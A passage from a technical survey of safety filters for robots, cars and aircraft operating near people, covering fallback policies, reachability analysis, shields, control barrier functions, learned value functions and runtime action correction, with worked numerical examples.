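A person walking at 1.6 metres per second who reacts within half a second and slows by at least 2 metres per second every second stops within 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 metres. This increases the distance the robot needs from 1.31 metres to 2.75. Driving slowly does not reduce the extra distance. The theorem establishes only that the other party is able to stop, so someone looking at a phone can still walk into the robot.

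A robot must drive more slowly to guarantee the stronger properties. Mitsch and colleagues calculate how fast a robot may drive in a corridor where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away, if the robot can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared and decides 20 times a second. The limit is 1.48 metres per second if the obstacle cannot move, and 0.77 if it can approach at 1 metre per second. If the robot must also leave room for a person who reacts in half a second and slows at 1 metre per second squared, the same formulas give a limit of only about 0.13. In a doorway with 0.25 metres of clearance, the robot cannot guarantee that last property at any speed.

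Passive orientation safety suits robots that cannot see in every direction. The robot must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path, because something may be standing just outside that area. Hsu and colleagues prove a similar result for a robot exploring unmapped surroundings. Its filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within space already known to be free. A car can apply the same rule at a blind bend by driving slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road it can see.

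### Braking, pulling over and clearing a junction

Braking in lane needs no gap in the traffic alongside, so it is available almost everywhere, but it relies on the driver behind to brake in time and leaves the car stopped in a traffic lane. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but it requires a hard shoulder and an assumption about the vehicles in the lanes the car has to cross. A filter can keep both options available and pull over where the check succeeds. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), which deals with moving obstacles hidden from view, lists lane-keeping and steering towards a designated region among the practical designs.

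At a junction, the fallback has to depend on where the car is. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a car that sees a yellow light and must either coast past the junction before the light turns red or stop before the junction. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and needs 12 metres to cross the junction. It takes 22.5 metres to stop, so it can stop in time from 30 metres away but not from 20. From 20 metres, it has to travel 32 metres to clear the junction, which takes 2.1 seconds. If the light turns red after 2 seconds, neither option works. But if every yellow light lasts at least 2.3 seconds, the car can do one or the other wherever it is when the light turns yellow.

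Cross traffic requires further assumptions. In Mitsch and colleagues' intersection model, the robot may pass in front of another vehicle only if it would get through even if that vehicle accelerated the whole way, so the designer must assume a maximum acceleration for the vehicle. Passing behind it requires assuming a minimum speed, because a vehicle that stopped in the middle would block the intersection. A fallback that keeps the machine moving past other people generally requires more assumptions about them than one that stops.

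### Aircraft and learned fallbacks

An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its terminal set has to consist of flying states, such as a holding pattern in clear airspace. The pull-up that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot, for example, took the aircraft away from the ground but left it flying. Each lap of a holding pattern returns the aircraft to the same position and speed, so the pattern is invariant if the state leaves out fuel. Once the state includes fuel, no set of flying states is invariant, because the aircraft eventually runs out.

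Gurriet offers a weaker guarantee for such cases, in which the system need not be able to stay in the terminal set. The filter ensures that the system either remains safe and able to reach the terminal set within a fixed time, or arrives there. What happens on arrival has to be handled separately. Gurriet compares this with the American rule that airliners crossing an ocean must stay within a set flying time of an airfield, while other procedures cover the landing itself.

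Some machines need a fallback too complicated to write by hand. Hsu and colleagues demonstrate a four-legged robot that avoids falling when a person kicks it by using a policy trained with reinforcement learning. They train it against a second policy that learns to choose the most harmful disturbances. A learned fallback may work from many more states than a simple rule, which gives the task policy more freedom, but training does not prove that the fallback works from any particular state.

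The filter can restore the guarantee by checking the learned policy's predicted path against every allowed disturbance before each action. If the check fails, the filter rejects the action, so a badly trained fallback reduces performance but does not break the guarantee. Another method simulates a sample of possible disturbances, and its guarantee holds with a stated probability. Both methods still need a policy that provably keeps the machine inside the terminal set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the fallback to match a certified controller once the system enters a small base set. A learned policy can meet this condition by handing over to that controller when the system enters the base set.

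### Deriving the conditions automatically

The designer often knows which actions are available but not when each is safe. To use CESAR, the designer writes an incomplete model of the system that specifies the actions, the equations of motion and the failure to avoid. CESAR then fills in the safe set and the condition under which the filter may pass each action.

It begins with the states from which one action, held for ever, avoids failure. Kabra and colleagues write this set as I⁰. For a train at position p and speed v that must stop before a point e, with brakes that slow it at a rate B, the action is braking and the set is

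e − p > v²/2B.

The train may accelerate at a rate A until its next decision, at most T seconds later, if it will still be in this set at that point. This gives the condition

e − p > v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/2B.

For the train, one action is enough, because if braking cannot keep it safe, no other action can. Other systems have to switch between actions, so CESAR adds to I⁰ all states from which holding some action for a time chosen in advance leads safely into I⁰. The result, I¹, is the set of states from which a fallback with at most one switch works. Repeating the step gives I², I³ and so on. If a step adds no new states, allowing more switches will not add any either.

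One example is a robot that moves at a constant speed and can only go left or down. It is in a horizontal corridor that ends in a wall on the left, and a side passage leads down before the wall. In the side passage, going down is safe forever, so the passage is I⁰. In the corridor to the right of the passage, neither action is safe forever, but the robot can go left and then turn down. I¹ includes this stretch if the passage is wider than the distance the robot covers between decisions. If the passage is narrower, the robot might go past it before its next chance to turn. A robot already in the dead end has no safe action, however many times it switches.

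A power station that must deliver a quota of energy by a deadline, without ever running out of stored energy, needs a fallback that allows two switches between charging and delivering, because it may have to charge, then deliver, then charge again. If the program considered only fallbacks without a switch, it would treat the station as safe only after the quota had been met.

CESAR solved eight problems of this kind in 14 to 49 seconds each, and a separate theorem prover confirmed every solution. In six of them it found the largest possible safe set, and three of those six required switching. The method misses states that only endless switching can keep safe. Kabra and colleagues give the example of a car that has to keep a constant speed round a circular track, so it can never settle on one action. The computation needed for the algebra also rises very steeply as models grow. None of the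 eight problems includes another person. The environment determines only when the controller next acts, so including people means adding their actions to the model, which makes the algebra harder.

### Fallback and recovery

A fallback starts inside the safe set and is proven to keep the system there, whereas a *recovery policy* starts outside the set and tries to bring the system back in. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. Model predictive shielding, for example, simulates the fallback before each action. According to Kim and colleagues, its original version divides the fallback into a "recovery" part that reaches the terminal set and a part that stays there. Both parts belong to the fallback because the filter checks them before it allows an action.

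A recovery policy cannot have the same guarantee outside the maximal safe set because, by definition, people can cause a failure from there using only allowed actions, whatever the machine does. If the filter's safe set is smaller than the maximal one, some states outside the filter's set may still be safe. But if the designer could prove that a recovery policy works from those states, the policy could serve as a second fallback. Those states would then become part of the filter's safe set, so the only states left outside it would be those for which nobody has such a proof.

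Suppose the robot on the line is at speed 3 with a gap of 7, one cell short of what the fallback needs. If it slows down by one cell per turn, it will stop without a failure unless the person takes two steps on each of the next two turns. That may be unlikely, and braking is worth trying. But the guarantee now depends on the person not doing something that the analysis allowed for.

Gurriet gives an example with the Segway, this time fitted with a third wheel so that it could not fall over. The task controller commanded full power towards the end of the permitted stretch, and the filter's model assumed a mass of 70 to 75 kilograms. The empty vehicle stayed within the limits. When it carried an extra 57 kilograms, the filter had no acceptable actions left, and a simple emergency rule drove the motors against the direction of travel, but the vehicle still left the permitted stretch. After Gurriet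 recomputed the safe set for masses from 70 to 130 kilograms, the filter kept the vehicle within the limits both with and without the load.

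## Computing which states are safe

A designer can use a fallback to prove that certain states are safe, but a different policy might keep the system safe when it starts in other states too. To find the maximal safe set, the designer has to consider every possible policy. The usual method is to treat the situation as a game in which the robot tries to avoid failure and the person, limited to the allowed actions, tries to cause it.

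### Removing states pass by pass

The computation starts with every state that is not a failure. In each pass, it keeps a state only if the robot has an action that leads to a remaining state, whatever the person then does. Removing some states can leave others without such an action, so the passes continue until one removes nothing.

Suppose the person on the line takes at most one step per turn. A stopped robot can stay stopped, so every state at speed 0 remains in the set. At speed 1 the robot can stop on the next turn, so a gap of 1 is enough. At speed 2 it can slow only to speed 1. The gap then shrinks by up to two cells, because the robot moves one cell and the person may move another, so the robot needs a gap of 3 to end the turn with a gap of at least 1. At speed 3 it can slow only to speed 2, and the gap shrinks by up to three cells, so the first pass requires a gap of 4.

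But from a gap of 4, the robot may reach speed 2 with a gap of 1, a state that the same pass has removed. The second pass therefore raises the required gap to 6 at speed 3, which leaves a gap of at least 3 when the robot reaches speed 2. The third pass removes nothing.

| Smallest remaining gap | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first pass | 1 | 3 | 4 |
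| After the second pass | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| After the third pass | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The remaining states form a safe set, because in each of them the robot has an action that keeps it in the set. No larger safe set exists, because the person can force a failure from every state the computation removed. In a model with finitely many states, the passes must end, because each one except the last removes at least one state.

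Repeating the computation with other limits on the person gives these least safe gaps:

| Most steps per turn | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Each extra step adds one cell at speed 2 and two cells at speed 3. The last row matches the gaps from which the braking fallback worked, so no other fallback would give the robot more freedom here.

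The table also determines which speeds the robot may choose. To move at speed 3 for a turn, the robot needs enough room for the three cells it will move, the steps the person may take, and the smallest safe gap at speed 3. If the person takes at most one step per turn, that is 3 + 1 + 6 = 10 cells. If the person may take two, it is 3 + 2 + 8 = 13.

### A margin for every state

The passes only sort states into safe and unsafe. Hsu and colleagues trace a more informative version to Isaacs, who distinguished "games of kind", which one side wins, from "games of degree", where the sides compete over a quantity. For example, a pursuit becomes a game of degree if the pursuer tries to minimise the closest distance between the players and the evader tries to maximise it. The evader escapes if that distance is greater than the capture radius.

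For a safety filter, the quantity is a margin g(x), which is negative in failure states and non-negative elsewhere. (In this formula g is not the gap.) Let V₀(x) = g(x), and compute

Vₙ₊₁(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of Vₙ(f(x, u, d)) }.

Vₙ(x) is the smallest margin that the robot can guarantee over the next n turns. It can only fall or stay the same as n grows. When it stops changing, the result V satisfies

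V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

The maximal safe set contains the states where V(x) ≥ 0, and an action u is safe if V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0 for every allowed d.

On the line, the margin can be the gap minus 1 while the robot is moving and a large positive number once it has stopped. Suppose the person can take two steps per turn, and the robot is at speed 3 with a gap of 10. If the robot brakes and the person keeps approaching, the gap falls to 6 and then to 3 before the robot stops. The margins are 9, 5 and 2, so V is 2, which is also the number of cells by which the starting gap exceeds the smallest safe gap, 8. If the gap starts at 7 instead, the margins are 6, 2 and −1, so V is −1 and the state is unsafe.

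The computation has to start from g because the final equation also has useless solutions. For example, if no margin is below −100, then setting V(x) = −100 in every state satisfies the equation but classifies every state as unsafe. Learning methods have to avoid such solutions.

### Who moves first

In the recursion the robot commits to an action, and the person then chooses the worst reply. If the robot could see the person's step first, it would do at least as well, because it could always ignore what it had seen:

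max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ≤ min over d of max over u of V(f(x, u, d)).

Letting the robot move after it sees the person's move can enlarge the safe set but never shrink it. On the line, the smallest safe gaps stay the same, because slowing down is the robot's best response to any step. However, the order changes which actions the filter can allow. For example, at speed 2 with a gap of 7, a robot that moves first cannot keep its speed if the person can take two steps. If the robot has already seen the person stand still that turn, it can keep its speed, because the next gap will be 5.

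The order in which the robot and the person act can change the safe set. Suppose a robot is moving too fast to stop and must pass a person through one of two lanes, and the person can step into either. If the robot must choose first, the person can block its lane, so the state is unsafe. The state is safe if the robot sees which lane the person steps into before choosing, because it can take the other one.

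A designer who chooses the wrong order of moves for the robot and the person may overestimate the safe set. A camera image shows where a person was a moment ago, and the person keeps moving while the robot acts. If the model lets the robot respond to a step the person has not yet taken, it can classify unsafe states as safe. Having the robot move first in the model avoids this error and also covers people who watch the robot and react to it.

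The order matters less when turns are short. If the robot's action and the person's action enter the equations of motion as separate terms, the change in V over a short time is roughly the sum of their effects, so each side's best choice does not depend on the other's.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, and solving it to find the safe states is called *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. With f now giving the rate at which the state changes, the value over a period ending at time T satisfies

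min{ g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = g(x).

At least one of the two terms must be zero. If the first is zero, the smallest margin is the current one. If the second is zero, the value stays constant when both sides act optimally. States with a negative value at time 0 are those from which the opponent can force a failure by time T. As T grows, the set of remaining states approaches the maximal safe set.

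Standard solvers compute and store V at the points of a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compute such a solution for two aircraft, one of which tries to collide with the other. Three variables describe their relative position and heading, and with 81 values of each the grid has 531,441 points. Describing each aircraft's position and heading separately would take six variables and about 280 billion points. A drone model with 13 variables would need more than 10²⁴ points.

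Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, notes that even problems below the limit of about six variables take seconds to minutes to solve. A pedestrian's position and velocity already account for four variables. Each solution also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot exploring a building would need to compute a new solution after every observation.

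Relative coordinates help, as they do for the two aircraft. Derajić computes the safe states for a robot and a single moving obstacle, trains a network on the result, and combines one copy of the network for each nearby obstacle. This works for any number of obstacles without retraining, but the combined result is not guaranteed to be safe. A robot that could avoid either of two people alone may still be trapped between them if the only way to escape one is to move towards the other.

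### Shields for finite models

Computer scientists use the pass-by-pass method to compute a shield for a finite model. Alshiekh and colleagues start with two finite-state models, one that tracks whether the system has kept its safety rules and one that describes what the environment may do. The two models together define a game, and the shield allows exactly the actions that lead to a state from which the system can still win.

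One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must hold its position for three seconds after every switch. The resulting game has 602 states.

The shield keeps the valve closed when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At the maximum inflow, three seconds would add 6 litres, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. Between these limits, the shield allows any action by the system that is learning to run the tank efficiently.

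In each round of the game, the shield receives an observation and then chooses which actions to allow. These actions must be safe whatever the next observation is, so the environment still moves after the system, as in the recursion above.

The assumptions about the environment are part of the definition of winning. If the environment does something that the model rules out, the system counts as having won the game from then on. For the robot on the line, this would happen if a person assumed to take at most two steps took a third. Because of this rule, the shield does not have to handle behaviour outside the model, but it also offers no protection after the assumption has failed, even if the robot could still have avoided a collision.

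The number of states in the game grows quickly with the number of people. If each person can be in any of 100 places, three people multiply it by a million. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces the computation by splitting a problem into smaller models that exchange information. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) extend their shield-building program, Tempest, to games with several players and random events, and connect it to standard reinforcement-learning software.

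### Control barrier functions

A designer who cannot compute the maximal safe set can look for a smaller one described by a control barrier function h. From every state where h is non-negative, some available action must satisfy

∇h · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The α on the right is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall quickly while it is large, less quickly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero.

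Suppose a robot moves towards a wall and can set its speed v directly, h is its distance to the wall in metres, and α(h) = h. Since h falls at the rate v, the condition becomes v ≤ h. The robot may travel at 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away. If it always moves as fast as the condition allows, its distance shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. A barrier function slows the robot gradually but intervenes earlier than a filter based on the maximal safe set, which would let the robot approach at full speed and stop it at the last moment.

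For most vehicles and robots, the condition is linear in the action, so a filter can find the nearest permitted action by solving a small quadratic program.

### Barrier functions around people

If a person takes the place of the wall, the condition must hold for every allowed human action:

max over u of min over d of ∇h · f(x, u, d) ≥ −α(h(x)).

If the person walks towards the robot at up to 1.6 metres per second, the limit on the robot's speed becomes v ≤ h − 1.6. At 2 metres the robot may move at only 0.4 metres per second, at 1.6 metres it must stop, and when the person is closer than that it must back away. If it cannot reverse, no action satisfies the condition there, so h is not a valid barrier function for this robot.

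Limited brakes cause a similar problem. A real robot cannot set its speed instantly, so it may be close to the person and moving too fast before the filter can do anything about it. The function has to take account of the speed. For brakes that slow the robot at a rate b and a person who approaches at up to W, a suitable choice is

h = z − v²/2b − W·v/b,

where z is the distance between them. This subtracts the clearance for passive safety from the actual distance. Under full braking, h changes at the rate W − w, where w is the person's actual approach speed. As long as w does not exceed W, h therefore cannot fall while the robot is moving. After the robot stops, the person can still walk up to it, so the designer must separately count a stationary robot as safe.

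The function is valid only for the braking strength it assumes. For a car approaching a stationary queue with brakes that can slow it at 5 metres per second squared, the function becomes h = z − v²/10. If the brakes are wet and achieve only 2.5 metres per second squared, h falls at 10 metres per second when the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, even under full braking. The car will leave the safe set, and no choice of α can prevent this.

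A simple formula gives the safe states for a robot braking on a straight line, but generally not for a car that can steer among several people. According to Derajić, barrier functions designed by hand typically cover only part of the maximal safe set or become invalid once the limits of the motors and brakes are included. Sum-of-squares programming searches for a barrier function automatically, but it generally requires both the dynamics and the function to be polynomials. Hsu and colleagues note that the value V from the recursion is a valid barrier function for the maximal safe set if it is smooth. However, V often has kinks, and computing it is subject to the same limit on the number of variables.

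### Training a network to replace the grid

A neural network can represent V without a grid. DeepReach, a method from 2021, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states. Other methods use reinforcement learning, often with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 to make training stable. A common form of the discounted equation is

V(x) = (1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

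The discounted equation has only one solution, which rules out the useless ones, but that solution differs from the true value because discounting gives too much weight to the present margin. For the robot at speed 3 with a gap of 7, facing a person who can take two steps per turn, the true value is −1. With γ = 0.9 the discounted value is −0.03, and with γ = 0.8 it is 0.88, so the unsafe state appears safe. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) obtain stable training without discounting by solving a series of smaller problems backwards in time. They prove that the exact version of their method approaches the true value as the time steps shrink, but the trained network only approximates that version.

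Even a small average error in V can matter, because a slight error near the edge of the safe set can change V's sign. DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally. In a six-variable version of the aircraft game, Givens and colleagues found that DeepReach's value was too high in about half of all states, and that it classified 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe. Their method, ConDR, mainly penalises errors that make a state look safer than it is, and is designed to give a value slightly below the true one. It classified 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe.

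They then used the networks as filters, starting from states that the exact solution had shown to be safe. The opponent either steered straight at the other aircraft or followed a learned strategy. These are the shares of runs that ended in a collision:

| Variables and opponent | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, steering straight at the aircraft | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Three, learned strategy | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
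| Six, steering straight at the aircraft | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Six, learned strategy | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

An exact filter would have prevented these collisions, except any caused by small errors from the grid and the time steps. ConDR misclassified very few unsafe states but still failed in up to 7.8% of runs. One likely reason is that a filter intervenes at the edge of the safe set, where the errors are concentrated. The filter also uses the gradient of V to choose its evasive manoeuvre, and Derajić points out that this gradient can be wrong even where the sign of V is right.

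When Givens and colleagues removed the part of the training that rules out useless solutions, the network classified every state as unsafe, so the filter intervened constantly, but its manoeuvres were ineffective. In the three-variable game against the simpler opponent, the aircraft crashed in 35% of runs, about twice as often as without a filter.

ConDR's safety margin also gives some protection if the opponent is faster than assumed. In tests where the pursuer was faster than in the model and the other aircraft slower by the same percentage, the collision rate stayed roughly level up to a difference of about 2% with a margin of 0.02, 5% with 0.05 and 10% with 0.10. Larger margins made the computed safe set less accurate.

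### How far learned values scale

Learned value functions can now handle far more variables than a grid can. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report results for an 80-variable system that has to reach a target. The network wrongly predicted success for about 2% of the states that cannot reach the target. The researchers could measure this error because the system splits into simple parts, so an exact solution is available. Most systems of this size do not split this way, so the result is weak evidence of the error rate for a robot among people.

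Without an exact solution, researchers can estimate the error by simulating many starting states. Feng and colleagues did this for a drone model with 13 variables that had to fly through a gate. Their network classified only 3.73% of all states as safe, because failure is already unavoidable from most random starting states. The statistical test certified that at most 1% of starting states lead to failure within a subset covering 3.65% of all states. It could not certify any safe states for either of the two methods they compared it with. Such a certificate still allows some failures, and a person who seeks out the network's errors may cause them in more than 1% of starts.

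In simulated racing at about 9 metres per second, Feng and colleagues' filter prevented all collisions with the track walls in 50 trials of 40 seconds each. Without it, the car crashed in about half the trials. A small physical car then completed ten laps without a collision. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) search for states where a learned value is wrong and retrain the network on them. They also report no violations in simulated and physical racing.

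Few of the largest tests include an opponent. Lee and colleagues test systems with 13 and 40 variables, but their equations contain no disturbance. ConDR's 9-variable and 13-variable tests have no opponent either. These results show that networks can represent values in many dimensions, but not how well the networks withstand a person who exploits their mistakes.

### Proving that a learned function is valid

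*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no built-in guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning. Some properties can, however, be built into the network. Givens et al. and Derajić both compute V as the known margin g minus a non-negative correction, so even a badly trained network never classifies a failure state as safe. It can still classify a state as safe when failure from that state is unavoidable.

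Ruling out those errors too requires checking the barrier condition in every state of the claimed safe set, because samples leave gaps however many are taken. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) divide the states into small regions and calculate upper and lower bounds for the network and its gradient in each. If the bounds prove that the condition holds throughout a region, that region needs no further checking. If they prove a violation, the function is invalid. Otherwise the program splits the region in two and checks each half.

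Vertovec and colleagues verified networks for all six of their test problems. The fastest verification took under 2 seconds, while the slowest took 36 minutes and required about 3 million regions. An older type of solver took more than 10 minutes on the problem that the new method verified fastest, and it ran out of time on two others. None of the test problems includes a disturbance. To account for a person's behaviour, the program would also have to prove the condition for every allowed human action in each region.

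*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate check by training on whole sets of states, so the function is valid as soon as training succeeds. Its tests include a system with four variables. The number of variables is still the main obstacle to verifying functions by splitting regions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which verifies a related kind of function, reports that the computation required grows rapidly with each added variable and can eventually make a proof impractical.

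## Checking and correcting each action while the system runs

Once the designer has a safe set, or a fallback that defines one, the filter applies it in a loop that repeats many times a second. In each cycle, the filter

1. reads the current state from the sensors,
2. receives the action that the task policy proposes,
3. works out every state that could follow, given the allowed human actions, and
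4. passes the action if the fallback would still work from all those states, and otherwise replaces it.

Suppose the robot on the line is at speed 2 with a gap of 6, and the person takes at most one step per turn. If the robot speeds up to 3, the next gap is 3 if the person stands still and 2 if the person steps forward. If it stays at speed 2, the next gap is 4 or 3. The filter has to check whether each of these states is safe.

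### Looking up the answer or simulating the fallback

A filter with a precomputed safe set looks up the smallest safe gap at the new speed. At speed 3 that gap is 6, so the filter blocks the robot from speeding up. At speed 2 it is 3, so the robot may keep its speed. If the designer has computed a value function instead, the filter checks that the function is non-negative in every state that could follow.

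A filter without such a table can simulate the fallback, which slows the robot by 1 each turn. It keeps track of every gap the person could produce, and these gaps form the forward-reachable set:

| Proposed speed | Gap after this turn | After one turn of the fallback | After two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 3, at speed 3 | −1 to 1, at speed 2 | (already failed) |
| 2 | 3 to 4, at speed 2 | 1 to 3, at speed 1 | 0 to 3, at rest |

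If the robot speeds up, the gap may fall below 1 while the robot is still moving, so the filter rejects that action. If the robot keeps its speed, it can still come to rest without a failure, whatever the person does. The simulation and the table agree here because slowing down is the robot's best response to any step the person takes. With a weaker fallback, the simulation would reject some actions that the table allows.

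A lookup takes almost no time, but the table is valid only for the model and surroundings the designer computed it for. Hobbs and colleagues note that a simulation is easier to adapt to changes, because the filter needs only new parameters. However, its predictions become less accurate the longer the fallback takes. The designer can shorten the simulation by computing a larger terminal safe set in advance, so most filters that simulate still rely on some computation done beforehand.

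With several people and continuous positions, the filter can't list every possible state. It can instead enclose them in simple shapes, such as boxes, that are slightly too large. The extra room may make the filter reject some safe actions, but it never lets an unsafe one through.

Hsu and colleagues describe reachability-based trajectory design, a method that combines the two approaches. Before the robot starts, the designer calculates how far it could stray from each of a family of planned manoeuvres. During operation, the filter discards every manoeuvre from which the robot might not be able to stop without a collision, and the task policy chooses among the rest.

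### Switching to the fallback or changing the action slightly

After rejecting speed 3, the filter still has to choose a speed. A *switching* filter applies the fallback, which slows the robot to 1. A *minimal-change* filter picks 2, the closest speed to 3 that passes the test.

The difference grows over several turns. Suppose the task policy always asks the robot to go one cell per turn faster, up to speed 3. The person happens to stand still throughout, but the filter must still allow for a step. From a gap of 6 at speed 2, the robot then moves at these speeds:

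| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimal-change filter | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both robots end up 2 cells from the person. With the minimal-change filter, the robot slows down steadily and stops on the fourth turn. With the switching filter, it starts and stops four times, because the task policy speeds up again each time the fallback has made the situation safer. Engineers call this *chattering*. Hobbs and colleagues note that it can wear out motors, interrupt other components and make passengers uncomfortable.

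One remedy is to *latch* the fallback, keeping it in control until a separate release condition holds. Hess and colleagues write that longer activations reduce chattering but give the task policy less time in control. Another remedy is to blend the proposed action gradually into the fallback near the edge of the safe set.

For continuous actions, a filter with a control barrier function h can find the smallest change by solving a quadratic program:

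minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to ∇h · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where u_task is the proposed action and u must also stay within the limits of the motors and brakes.

Hess and colleagues apply this to the vehicle that approaches an obstacle at 6 metres per second under a controller that never brakes. They use h = z − v²/10, where z is the distance to the obstacle, and α(h) = 2h. If the vehicle brakes at a rate b, then h falls at the rate v − v·b/5. The condition limits this rate to 2h, so the vehicle has to brake at a rate of at least

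b = 5 − 10·h/v.

At 6 metres per second, this is zero or negative until the obstacle is 6.6 metres away. Braking then builds up gradually. The switching filter starts braking at 3.6 metres, immediately at the full 5 metres per second squared. The smoother filter therefore overrides the controller for 3 metres in which coasting would still have been safe.

When a machine has several dangers to avoid at once, separate filters can require incompatible actions. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. With separate filters, a simple rule is to handle the most urgent threat first, as a pilot would, but the aircraft may then cross the boundary while it climbs. A combined filter can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more to develop.

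### Planning a new fallback in every cycle

*Model predictive shielding* runs the simulation test with a fallback policy the designer chose in advance, and switches to that policy if the test fails. The basic version assumes an exact model and simulates a single path, so a filter operating around people has to use the forward-reachable set instead.

A *predictive safety filter* has no fixed fallback and searches for a suitable sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} in every cycle:

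minimise ‖u₀ − u_task‖² subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), no x_k in F, and x_N in the terminal safe set.

Only the first planned action needs to resemble the proposed one, because the rest are an emergency plan. The machine carries out the first action, and the filter then plans again from the new state. If a safe plan can follow the proposed action, the filter leaves that action unchanged.

The filter by Hess and colleagues plans 30 steps of 0.05 seconds ahead and requires the vehicle to be at rest at the end of the plan. Since the plan lasts 1.5 seconds and the brakes slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second each second, the filter can handle speeds up to 7.5 metres per second. Below that limit, it stops the vehicle in nearly the same way as a switching filter that uses the whole maximal safe set, even though its own terminal set contains little more than states in which the vehicle is at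 rest.

To allow for disturbances, the filter can plan as if there were none but enlarge the failure set, shrink the terminal set and reserve part of the motors' power for corrections. Near a pedestrian, the enlarged failure set has to cover, at each step of the plan, every place the person could have reached by then.

The search is hard when the equations of motion are complicated or obstacles leave several separate ways through. An optimiser that improves a plan little by little may get stuck, for instance between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, therefore test many random plans instead. In each cycle, their filter

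1. predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to,
2. draws a number of action sequences and simulates each of them from that state,
3. passes the proposed action if at least one sequence is safe, and stores the safest one as a backup, and
4. otherwise applies the first action of the backup stored earlier, and extends that backup by an action that keeps the system in the terminal safe set.

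Earlier filters of this kind usually drew their sequences from a single bell-shaped distribution, which represents separate safe routes poorly. Park and colleagues use a set of sample plans that move towards safer ones while pushing each other apart, so some can go left of an obstacle and others right.

Park and colleagues' safety proof holds even if the filter's random draws miss a safe plan, because the filter always has a stored backup. The only consequence is that it overrides an action needlessly. They also limit how often this happens. If more than 1% of the sequences the filter might draw are safe, the probability that 300 independent draws are all unsafe is below 5%. An override is therefore good evidence that safe plans are rare among those the filter tends to draw, though there may be safe plans that it hardly ever draws.

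The model in the proof has no disturbance, so it predicts the next state exactly. If a pedestrian moves differently from the prediction, the stored backup may no longer be safe. To give a robust guarantee around people, the method would have to test each sequence against every allowed human action.

### Delays and gaps between checks

So far the filter has had the exact state when it acts. In practice, cameras and computers need time, and even a short delay can make the filter allow an unsafe action. Suppose the filter on the line reads a gap of 6 at speed 2, but the reading is one turn old. The robot has since moved two cells and the person may have taken a step, so the real gap may be 3. The filter lets the robot keep its speed, which leaves a gap of at most 1. On the next turn the robot can slow only to speed 1, so it fails even if the person now stands still.

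The filter can correct for this by predicting from every state the system could have reached since the reading. Here, those states are gaps of 3 and 4. Speed 2 fails the test from a gap of 3, so the filter slows the robot to speed 1, which is safe from both gaps.

The older the data, the more states the filter has to account for. If a sensor stops working, a person who walks at 1.6 metres per second may move another 1.6 metres in any direction with each second that passes, and the robot soon has to stop. But the filter must first detect that the data are old, since a faulty sensor may keep repeating its last reading. Hobbs and colleagues describe separate monitors that check whether each component still sends a regular signal and whether its values are plausible.

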